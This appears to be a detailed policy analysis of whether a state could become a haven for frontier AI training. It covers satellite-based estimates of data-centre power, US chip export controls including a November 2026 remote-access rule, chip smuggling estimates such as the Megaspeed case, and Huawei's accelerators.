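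Chip supply may also delay the project. According to Epoch, reported export agreements suggest that G42 or Oracle can buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for the site. At Abilene, Epoch counts 50,000 chips as about 127,000 H100-equivalents. A year's allowance would therefore supply about 254,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly enough for the first 200 MW. The other 800 MW would need four more years' allowance in chips of that generation. Newer chips each draw more power, so the site would need fewer of them, but under a fixed allowance, filling the buildings could still take longer than Khazna takes to build them.

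### How outsiders measure a site

Epoch AI's analysts usually learn of a data centre from an announcement, a news report or another database, and then look for it in satellite images. Their *Methodology* explains that cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. In the United States, a developer normally also needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application often gives their number and capacity.

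The analysts estimate power from the cooling equipment, which has to match the heat from the chips. They identify the type of cooling unit, count and measure its fans, and compare it with the specifications of hundreds of products. Then they calculate:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the same building listed a water flow that converts to about 212 MW.

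To convert power into computing capacity, Epoch infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. It then adds the power drawn by servers and networking, which for Nvidia's GB200 systems brings the total to 1.74 times the chip's own rating. Each chip in these systems is rated at 1,200 watts, so it needs about 2,090 watts in total. One of Abilene's 103 MW buildings can therefore run about 49,000 chips, close to the 50,000 that Epoch believes it holds.

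Epoch reckons that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true figure for a site estimated at 200 MW would usually be between about 140 and 280 MW. Errors may be larger at unfamiliar sites, because Epoch adjusted its model to fit some of the same data it used to measure the errors. Based on equipment specifications alone, an estimate could be off by a factor of two. Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

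As of 6 November 2026, Epoch estimated that its directory covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 78 per cent. The directory mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and its coverage outside the United States is still growing, so the sites it lacks are not necessarily hard to find.

There is less public evidence in the places where a haven is more likely. Many countries do not publish permits online. Epoch has five high-resolution images of Abilene, the latest from July 2026, but only one of Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi. The difference is due more to money and attention than to any technical limit, since a recent commercial image costs a few hundred to several thousand dollars. Free lower-resolution images are available about every three days and are enough to follow land clearing and roof construction. A foreign ministry interested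 in the Abu Dhabi site could easily learn more than Epoch has.

### What size of site would outsiders find?

The Federation of American Scientists limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may be inside ordinary buildings. Epoch also warns that it may miss many sites below 100 MW. Both figures reflect what a few analysts can do with commercial images, usually after someone has announced the site, and neither has been tested as a threshold for enforcing a treaty.

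It is much less certain that outsiders would find an unannounced site. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably pick out very large data centres without knowing roughly where to look. Epoch's discoveries fit this. Its analysts recognised Amazon buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after a newspaper had reported that Amazon was building there, and they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, but there is no public information on how much better they would do.

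The amount of computation possible within a 100 MW limit also grows each year. With the hardware planned for Stargate UAE's first stage, a 100 MW site could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation, nearly two thirds of Grok 4's estimated training compute. With the more efficient chips planned for the full site, it could perform about 5.2 × 10²⁶, slightly more than the Grok 4 estimate. Satellite monitoring is therefore well suited to detecting the newest and largest runs, which need several hundred megawatts or more, but as chips improve it becomes less reliable for detecting runs that reach a given level of capability.

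Other evidence can fill some of the gap. A power plant built for data centres needs lenders, contractors and a fuel supply, and the financing of the Taqa and Ewec plant was public long before it could supply power. Heat can help show whether a finished site is running. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones, and the satellite company SatVu launched a thermal satellite in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. Its value for monitoring data centres is untested. Chip sales are probably the strongest clue for the supplier's government, which may see the order before the building has a roof. Staff are a weaker clue, because cars outside a data centre show only that someone is at work there, and the researchers who use the machines may be on another continent.

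Secrecy would in any case hurt a commercial haven. It needs lenders, chip suppliers and foreign customers, and would have trouble attracting them to a site it did not acknowledge. A government that wanted a single project for its own use would have less reason to disclose it, but would still need the chips.

### Seeing a building and knowing what runs in it

Strictly speaking, outsiders can detect only the capacity for a large training run, although Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that they can detect the run itself. A hall full of accelerators looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model, running an old one for customers or carrying out thousands of small experiments. Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to work out from them the number and type of chips and the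 power they draw. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The two positions are compatible, and neither gives an inspector a way to tell from satellite images whether a developer has broken a limit on training.

The company using a data center can change without any visible sign. xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own models. In May 2026, Anthropic, a competitor with different models and policies, agreed to use all of the site's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The building, chips and owner stayed the same, and the public knows about the change because the companies announced the deal. Epoch says that such rentals are often secret, and that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who is using it.

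An agreement that limited training would therefore need evidence from inside the site, such as operators' records or visits by inspectors. Nuclear safeguards are a precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to facilities as well as analysing satellite images. A state that had attracted developers by promising not to interfere would be reluctant to let inspectors in, so other governments might know that it had a gigawatt of computing power without knowing what it was being used for.

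### Months or years of warning

Judging by Abilene, a site on open land would take 16 to 19 months from land clearing to having enough power for a run of Grok 4's size. The run would take about three more months. A site of 800 MW to 1 GW takes about two and a half years at Abilene's pace or at the pace projected for Stargate UAE. With an empty factory and a quick source of power, as in Memphis, a large first system takes four to seven months.

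Other governments get that much warning only if they know from the start that the site is a data centre. At Ajman, fenced yards and storage units were visible in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced a data centre, but they could have belonged to almost any building project. The equipment that identifies a data centre arrives late in construction. At Abilene, the first building had its chillers in June 2025 and was fully operational in September. An observer who relied on the chillers alone to identify the site would have had about three months' notice instead of sixteen.

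If the site already exists, there may be no construction to see. A country could host a gigawatt of machines for foreign customers under ordinary commercial rules, and later loosen its laws or rent the machines to a developer that has fallen out with its own government. Other states would then have only as long to respond as the new tenant needs to move in its data and code and train a model, probably months. Their warning would come from legislation and contracts, and they would have to treat every large data centre in a permissive country as a possible site for a frontier training run.

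The warning's usefulness depends on what a government can do in response. Two years may be enough time to negotiate with the host country or pass a law on sales of the finished model, but a few months is seldom enough. A government that controls the supply of chips can act much later, because developers install them near the end of construction. Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene about a year after land clearing started, when most of the first building was already in place. Until then, a supplier's government could still have blocked the chips and left the owner with an expensive, empty building.

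## How far does US control over AI chips reach?

Nearly all accelerators come from companies under US jurisdiction, even when neither the factory nor the buyer is in the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, other Asian firms build them into servers, and the servers may reach a data centre in Malaysia without passing through an American port. A country that wants to become a haven therefore has to know both what Washington can forbid and what it is likely to forbid.

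### How a chip made in Taiwan falls under US law

Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* lists four kinds of goods covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR): goods of US origin, goods exported from the United States, foreign goods with more than a set share of US content (usually 25 per cent), and foreign goods that are the "direct product" of certain US technology or equipment. The last kind matters most for accelerators. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a product made entirely abroad from foreign parts can still qualify if its maker used a US design, US software or machines designed in the United States. Nvidia designs its GPUs in California and TSMC makes them with American tools, so they qualify on more than one ground. They remain under US rules even after a foreign company builds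 them into a server.

A shipment that comes under the EAR may or may not need a licence, depending on the chip, the destination and the companies involved.

BIS, the agency that administers the EAR, places advanced chips in a category called 3A090 and the computers that contain them in 4A090. It sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The stricter part of 3A090 starts at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

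BIS also sorts countries into groups. Group A:5 contains close partners. D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. Since late 2023, sending an advanced chip to a country in any of these three D groups has required a licence, unless the country is also in A:5 or the similar group A:6. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Vietnam and Kazakhstan among the countries that need a licence. BIS normally approves applications for countries subject to this requirement, except Macau and those in D:5, for which it normally refuses them. D:5 contains 24 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

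US controls on AI chips can depend on a company's nationality as well as its location. A company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS repeated this in May 2026, after its retreat from a later rule had left some doubt.

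Whoever ships the goods is responsible for getting any licence required. This can be an exporter in the United States, a "reexporter" that sends them from one foreign country to another, or a company that transfers them within one foreign country. A Taiwanese server maker may need American permission to supply a customer in Kuala Lumpur, and that customer may need permission too before selling the servers to another local company.

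### Other states with a hand on the supply

Countries other than the United States could also cut off the supply of accelerators. The table shows the steps in the supply chain that a few companies dominate.

| Step | Main companies | States with authority over them |
|---|---|---|
| Designing accelerators | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the accelerator | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
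| Advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

Taiwan could stop finished chips from reaching a haven almost immediately. South Korea's leverage is less direct, because its memory chips go to the companies that assemble accelerators, not to the data centres that buy them. The Netherlands and Japan control machines that a haven would need only if it tried to make its own chips, which would take far longer than building a data centre. A Dutch refusal to supply these machines would keep a small state dependent on foreign chipmakers, but would not stop it from running data centres on imported chips.

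These states can block exports without US approval, but they are much less free to allow exports that Washington opposes, because their companies' products often depend on US technology. In December 2024, BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment bound for China. Some of that equipment falls under the EAR if it contains even one US-origin chip.

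US control over AI chips still depends partly on allied cooperation. The United States acted alone when it first restricted advanced chips in October 2022. According to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), the long-term effect would depend on whether the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar rules. Japan and the Netherlands did restrict chipmaking equipment, and BIS apparently tried to match their rules in 2023, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). All these measures targeted China's chip industry. Allied governments might not agree with Washington about how to treat a haven that gave China no help.

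### From the China controls to the Diffusion Rule

The 2022 controls covered chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023, BIS dropped connection speed from the test and added performance density, so that buyers could not get around the limit by combining many smaller chips. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to make it harder for Chinese buyers to get chips through third countries.

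In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration went much further with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for advanced chips exported anywhere in the world, and divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies in the first tier could import chips almost freely, and arms-embargoed countries in the third could expect refusal. Most of the world was in the middle tier, where the rule capped each country's ordinary imports at 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. Operators vetted by BIS could import more, and small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer a year needed no licence.

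The AI Diffusion Rule is the only US chip rule so far that would have restricted havens in general. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, one of its purposes was to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. Luxembourg, Iceland, Paraguay, the UAE and Malaysia were in the middle tier. The cap would have limited each country to about a quarter of the 195,000 H100s needed for a training run the size of Grok 4's, unless a vetted operator supplied the rest.

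The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would stifle American innovation. But the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. During that time, a shipment to Iceland formally needed a licence, though BIS enforced the requirement only for the three D groups and for companies from embargoed countries. According to Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine the legal status of the press release that had suspended the rule.

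### What the November 2026 rule requires of data centres

BIS formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, released on 16 November 2026. The new rule, in force since 19 November, is mainly aimed at Chinese companies that rent foreign data centres.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere outside the United States, that provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from Macau or D:5 countries. BIS decides case by case. National Law Review converted the threshold into hardware:

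| Accelerator | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, dividing by 16 gives the speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30 per cent utilisation, 100 days at the threshold would yield:

- Peak speed: 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations a second
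- Work done: 7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a tenth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and less than half a per cent of the estimate for Grok 4. At this rate, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 70 years. The threshold, which WilmerHale calls notably low, therefore covers customers far below the frontier, including some that only want to fine-tune a model or run one for many users.

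The threshold is also far too low to monitor from space, since 758 H100s and their supporting equipment draw only about 1 MW. BIS therefore has to rely on what suppliers and data centres know about their customers.

Several provisions make the threshold harder to avoid:

- **Linked sites.** BIS adds up the computing power that a customer receives from data centres that share work as a single resource, even if only a digital network connects them.
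- **Intermediaries.** The rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or supplies models for a Chinese company. Holland & Knight expects this to force suppliers to look more closely at their customers' business.
- **Chips already installed.** An owner that starts to serve restricted companies above the threshold needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips, and there is no exemption for US companies that run data centres abroad.
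- **Existing customers.** A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to such companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS did not define "significant", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) expects it to mean anything over 12 million TPP.

A company that sells chips to a data centre must also obtain the data centre's records on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Sellers would therefore find it very hard to supply data centres in a haven that sold secrecy to its customers, as some tax havens have.

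The rule has some gaps. It exempts computing power used only for systems that recommend products or content, if the supplier reports it to BIS. The rule also doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in the United States, because chips in an American data centre have never been exported.

BIS also claims that part of this was already illegal. The 2023 rules restricted chips shipped "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, and BIS now says the phrase always covered data centres where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power. It has invited companies that broke the rules under this reading to report themselves. National Law Review points out that this reading will surprise many firms in China and South-East Asia, since the 2023 rules did not state it expressly.

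### Which countries need a licence

The second part of the rule applies based on where the chips are going, regardless of who will use them. Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion to China too high. BIS will judge each application partly on how well the country controls its own exports and cooperates on enforcement.

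Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report on the parties, products and quantities. Malaysian, Chinese and European companies therefore find it hardest to bring chips into Malaysia. An American developer that wanted to train a model there to avoid a law at home would not need a chip licence.

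Accounts of the rule differ on the UAE. Holland & Knight describes a new licence requirement for the country, while most other law firms mention only the other five countries. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), an earlier rule, explains the difference. In July, BIS moved the UAE out of the restricted D groups and into A:5, but said it would still require licences for advanced chips unless every end user was on an approved list. For the strongest chips, it relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which was still in the regulations. When BIS withdrew that requirement in November, the UAE would have fallen outside the controls altogether if the new rule had not named it. The UAE provision was new to the regulations, but companies had been subject to the same requirement since July.

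According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), the approved list consists of Emirati government agencies, the AI company G42 and its cloud business Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic was not on it in July. Other companies can ask to join, and BIS considers their record and ability to comply. State-owned corporations do not count as government agencies, so most of Abu Dhabi's large investors have no automatic right to receive chips.

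The table applies these rules to some possible hosts, assuming that no restricted company is involved.

| Host | A local company | A US developer |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland, Luxembourg, Paraguay | no licence | no licence |
| Malaysia | licence, decided case by case | no licence, monthly reports |
| UAE | no licence if approved, otherwise licence, normally granted | same |
| Saudi Arabia, Bahrain (both on the 2023 list) | licence, normally granted | same |

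The small states in the table that can import chips most freely lack the power or money for a gigawatt site, but richer states such as Norway and Switzerland can import chips just as freely.

### Chip designers and model weights

A state that could not buy accelerators might try to design its own and pay TSMC to make them. BIS has restricted this route too, mainly to stop Chinese designers from using foreign factories. Factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data centre chip, and they now need a licence to ship it to any country unless BIS recognises its designer.

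BIS vets "approved" designers individually, while "authorised" ones qualify largely by where they have their headquarters. A company headquartered outside Taiwan and country groups A:1 and A:5 cannot be authorised. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved. A new chip company in Paraguay would face the same obstacle. One in the UAE might not, because the country is now in A:5.

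These US rules no longer cover finished models, only chips and what data centres do with them. The Diffusion Rule had controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, including some trained abroad on chips subject to US rules. A model trained in a haven could therefore have become subject to US controls because of the hardware used to train it.

### Can BIS regulate computing services?

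BIS has a weaker legal basis for regulating computing services than for regulating shipments. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises it to regulate exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology. When a customer rents a chip, the chip stays where it is, so BIS used to treat such services as outside its regulations.

BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would bring such services under export control but has not become law. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed new powers, and doubts whether the existing statute covers every part of the rule.

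BIS can answer that the EAR define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, and that the new rule treats a switch to forbidden customers as such a change. On this view, BIS is still regulating the chip and has only added a condition on its use. The argument depends largely on whether renting time on a machine to a new customer changes the machine's end use, or whether its use was always to be rented out. It seems stronger for a data hall dedicated to one Chinese developer than for a cloud service with thousands of customers.

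If BIS lost this argument in court, it could still require a licence for every new chip sent to a haven, but would find it harder to control chips already there. That would help a state that loosened its AI laws only after its chips had arrived. The advantage would not last long, because if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, a stock of chips just large enough for one year's frontier run would provide only a fifth of what the next year's run needed.

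### Would Washington use this power against a haven?

The United States could act quickly. Under the November rule, the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS can also inform individual companies by letter that a particular shipment needs a licence. Export control rules are exempt from the usual requirements for public notice and comment, and the July rule on the UAE took effect four days before its formal publication.

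The grounds for action are also broad. BIS assesses license applications by their effect on national security and foreign policy, and a government that considered unregulated AI development dangerous could probably justify acting on either ground.

There is little sign so far that Washington wants to use chips this way. BIS justifies its controls by citing Chinese access and diversion, including smuggling, not how lightly a host country regulates AI. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of US export controls and might respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies. A small state that kept Chinese customers out but let everyone else train whatever they liked would be complying with those controls.

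Even towards China, US policy has both loosened and tightened. In January 2026, BIS published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that made some sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers possible. It limited shipments of each product to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and required the buyers to screen remote users. Ten months later, BIS issued the restrictions on rented computing power. It said that rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as evidence of a split within the government over whether to issue it.

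The US government's attitude would probably depend on whose laws the haven helped developers avoid. If developers were leaving Europe to avoid EU rules that the US government opposed, it would have little reason to withhold chips, and American suppliers would gain customers. If they were leaving the United States to avoid a limit on training, it would have an obvious reason to close the exemption for US companies in Malaysia and shorten the approved list for the UAE.

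Even host countries on good terms with the United States have little assurance of continued access to advanced chips. The Emirati companies G42 and Core42, for example, can receive them without a licence only until 6 April 2027. To stay on the list after that, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS for approval.

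## Could a state get enough chips without US consent?

If Washington refused to let chips go to a haven, the haven could try to buy Nvidia chips diverted from lawful channels or accelerators designed by Chinese companies, above all Huawei. Dealers sell the diverted chips mostly to customers in China. Chips designed in Europe or South Korea would not help much, because the same US rules generally cover them.

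### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Nobody can count diverted chips directly, so every estimate extrapolates from cases that became public. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Later work builds on this estimate, which multiplied a likely number of Chinese dealers by a likely volume for each. At the median, smuggling supplied about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

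Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two estimates of the chips diverted in 2024 and 2025, one from the supply side and one from the Chinese side. For the first, Epoch added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists allege went missing, discounted the total for claims that may be false, and scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of all diversion becomes known. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, it updated CNAS's calculation of dealers and volumes and got 700,000. The table gives Epoch's combined figures beside the earlier ones, in H100-equivalents with 90 per cent intervals.

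| | 2024 | 2025 | Total to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch took half of its method from CNAS.

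Epoch's list of allegations is also concentrated in two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for 252,000 of its roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents. In the larger case, prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers made by Supermicro, an American company, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China.

### What investigators have established about Megaspeed

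Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out. Its largest customer is the Chinese firm Alibaba. Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. Bloomberg counted at least 136,000 GPUs in those imports, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. The suspicion of large-scale diversion is based mainly on this gap of 50,000, which Epoch AI converts to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The gap does not prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did.

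Officials have confirmed less. In a joint statement of 17 November 2026, the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in the statement. On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked firms to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, did not assert in the rule that any diversion took place.

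Other claims remain in dispute. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the no-sell date (Tom's Hardware, *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*). Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that an internal review had found no diversion (UA.News, *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*). Singapore's police have a separate inquiry open.

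The case became a scandal in November 2026 because of reports of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that US authorities suspect her of spying for China, an allegation Beijing calls groundless. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the attorney general has said investigators have reached no conclusion, and none of this is evidence of where the chips went.

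Megaspeed could build up its large stock of chips openly, as an Nvidia partner, because a company in Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence during those years. Its imports show how much a little-known firm can collect while the United States permits the sales, but they are weak evidence of how much a would-be haven could collect if the United States refused.

### Could a small state buy from the same dealers?

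A training run of Grok 4's size needs 195,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers took more than three times that many to China in two years. But the full Stargate UAE campus, a gigawatt site, would hold about two million, more than the top of Epoch's range for smuggled chips.

Those totals are also spread over many sellers and buyers. Epoch lists 12 cases of diversion, and the median case involves about 2,200 H100-equivalents, about 1 per cent of the 195,000 the run needs. To buy that many from this market, a state would have to outbid Chinese customers for about 40 per cent of everything that reached China in 2025. It would get a mixture of chip models from different sellers, which would be harder to join into one training cluster than chips from a single large order.

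The price would be high but not prohibitive for a rich state. Epoch's figures for Supermicro and Megaspeed work out at $15,000 to $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price, and resold chips can cost one and a half to two times as much. At that markup, 195,000 H100-equivalents would cost roughly $4.5 billion to $7 billion, about as much as a complete site of that size with lawfully bought chips.

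Selling these chips is legal inside China, where dozens of dealers advertise to a large industry. A small state has no such market, and money would not create one. A hundred-megawatt data centre full of Nvidia chips would also stand out in a country that had no lawful way to get them. American enforcement is growing too. Washington is sending export-control officers to its embassies to work on smuggling, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

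A small state might have an advantage because investigators are looking for chips on their way to China. Chinese demand for smuggled chips could also fall if Chinese companies could buy more lawfully. From December 2025 to May 2026, the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional data in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Those chips may not all have been delivered, though, and Beijing has at times discouraged such purchases.

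A haven would find it harder to attract customers than to obtain chips. US rules forbid anyone from knowingly using or servicing a chip supplied in breach of export controls. An established developer with American staff, investors or customers could hardly train on such chips. A government running its own project, or a new company with no such ties, might accept the risk.

### Huawei's chips

Huawei rates its Ascend 910C at about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly four fifths of an H100's speed. It rates the newer Ascend 950 at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half of an H100's speed in that format and less than a quarter of that of Nvidia's B200. Each generation should be roughly twice as fast as the one before, and Huawei has brought forward the Ascend 960 to early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.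 The 960 would roughly match the H100, which dates from 2022.

To make up for weaker chips, Huawei links many of them with its own networking. Huawei says customers have deployed more than 1,000 910C "super-nodes", according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). A full super-node of this type holds 384 chips, so 1,000 of them would hold 384,000.

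Huawei does not publish its total output, but Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the year before. That many chips would equal about 480,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought about the same amount of computing power into China in 2025.

Export controls limit production by keeping the most advanced lithography machines and the latest accelerator memory from Chinese companies. Huawei has designed its own memory for the 950 but disclosed little about how much it can make. It recently raised the price of the 950DT, the version with faster memory, by 60 per cent and told customers that components were scarce. Huawei said in September 2026 that the 950 super-node had entered large-scale commercial use, but The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*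 described the line as still in limited production. The price rise is more consistent with limited production.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models. But it and other leading Chinese laboratories still rely largely on Nvidia chips for training, The Straits Times reports. A haven that trained a frontier model on Huawei's chips would therefore be doing something that Huawei's best Chinese customers still mostly avoid.

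### Would China supply a haven?

Foreign sales of Chinese AI chips have been tiny so far. Huawei has bid to supply 2,008 Ascend chips for Egyptian government data centres (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). Malaysia was considering Huawei's 910C for a $494 million project, and would have been the first foreign government known to choose Chinese accelerators over American ones. By comparison, the plan the US agreed with the UAE in May 2025 envisaged 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year (Egan, 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*), about 250 times the number in the Egyptian bid.

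The Chinese government has a motive to export more chips, because it backs a campaign to spread Chinese technology abroad and Huawei presents its chips as an alternative to American ones. But Huawei cannot meet demand at home, so every chip it exports means one fewer for Chinese companies. China would therefore need a good reason to send a hundred thousand chips to a small state.

We can only guess at the terms of such a sale, since no public contract of this size exists. Huawei would probably want the buyer to commit to its networking, software and later chips. The Chinese government might want diplomatic support, or access to whatever the site produced. Either condition would deter many of the Western developers a haven hoped to attract.

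The US also has some leverage over the use of Huawei's chips. In 2025, the Trump administration warned that using the 910C anywhere could violate US export rules, because it suspected Huawei of making the chip with American technology without the required licence. Washington cannot easily stop a delivery from Shenzhen, but it can threaten to cut the buyer off from American chips. It has also tried to offer buyers an alternative. After Huawei's bid in Egypt, the State Department began to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Some states may therefore benefit from a Chinese offer mainly because it prompts an American one, but a haven that Washington wanted to shut down could not count on that.

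### What still binds a state after delivery

Chips keep working after the supplier stops cooperating with their owner, but a large cluster needs constant repair. Meta reported that faulty GPUs and their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate, a cluster of 195,000 would have nearly 50 such faults a day. Some faults need only a restart, but others need a new part. Being on the Entity List makes it much harder for a company to get American spare parts and maintenance, and the restrictions also cover software. The owner could repair some machines with working parts from others, but the cluster would shrink over time.

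A state that obtained a large stock of American chips without US consent would have to replace them the same way within a few years, and by then the American authorities would know what to look for. If it bought from Huawei instead, it would have a willing supplier of parts and upgrades, but would depend on China rather than the United States.

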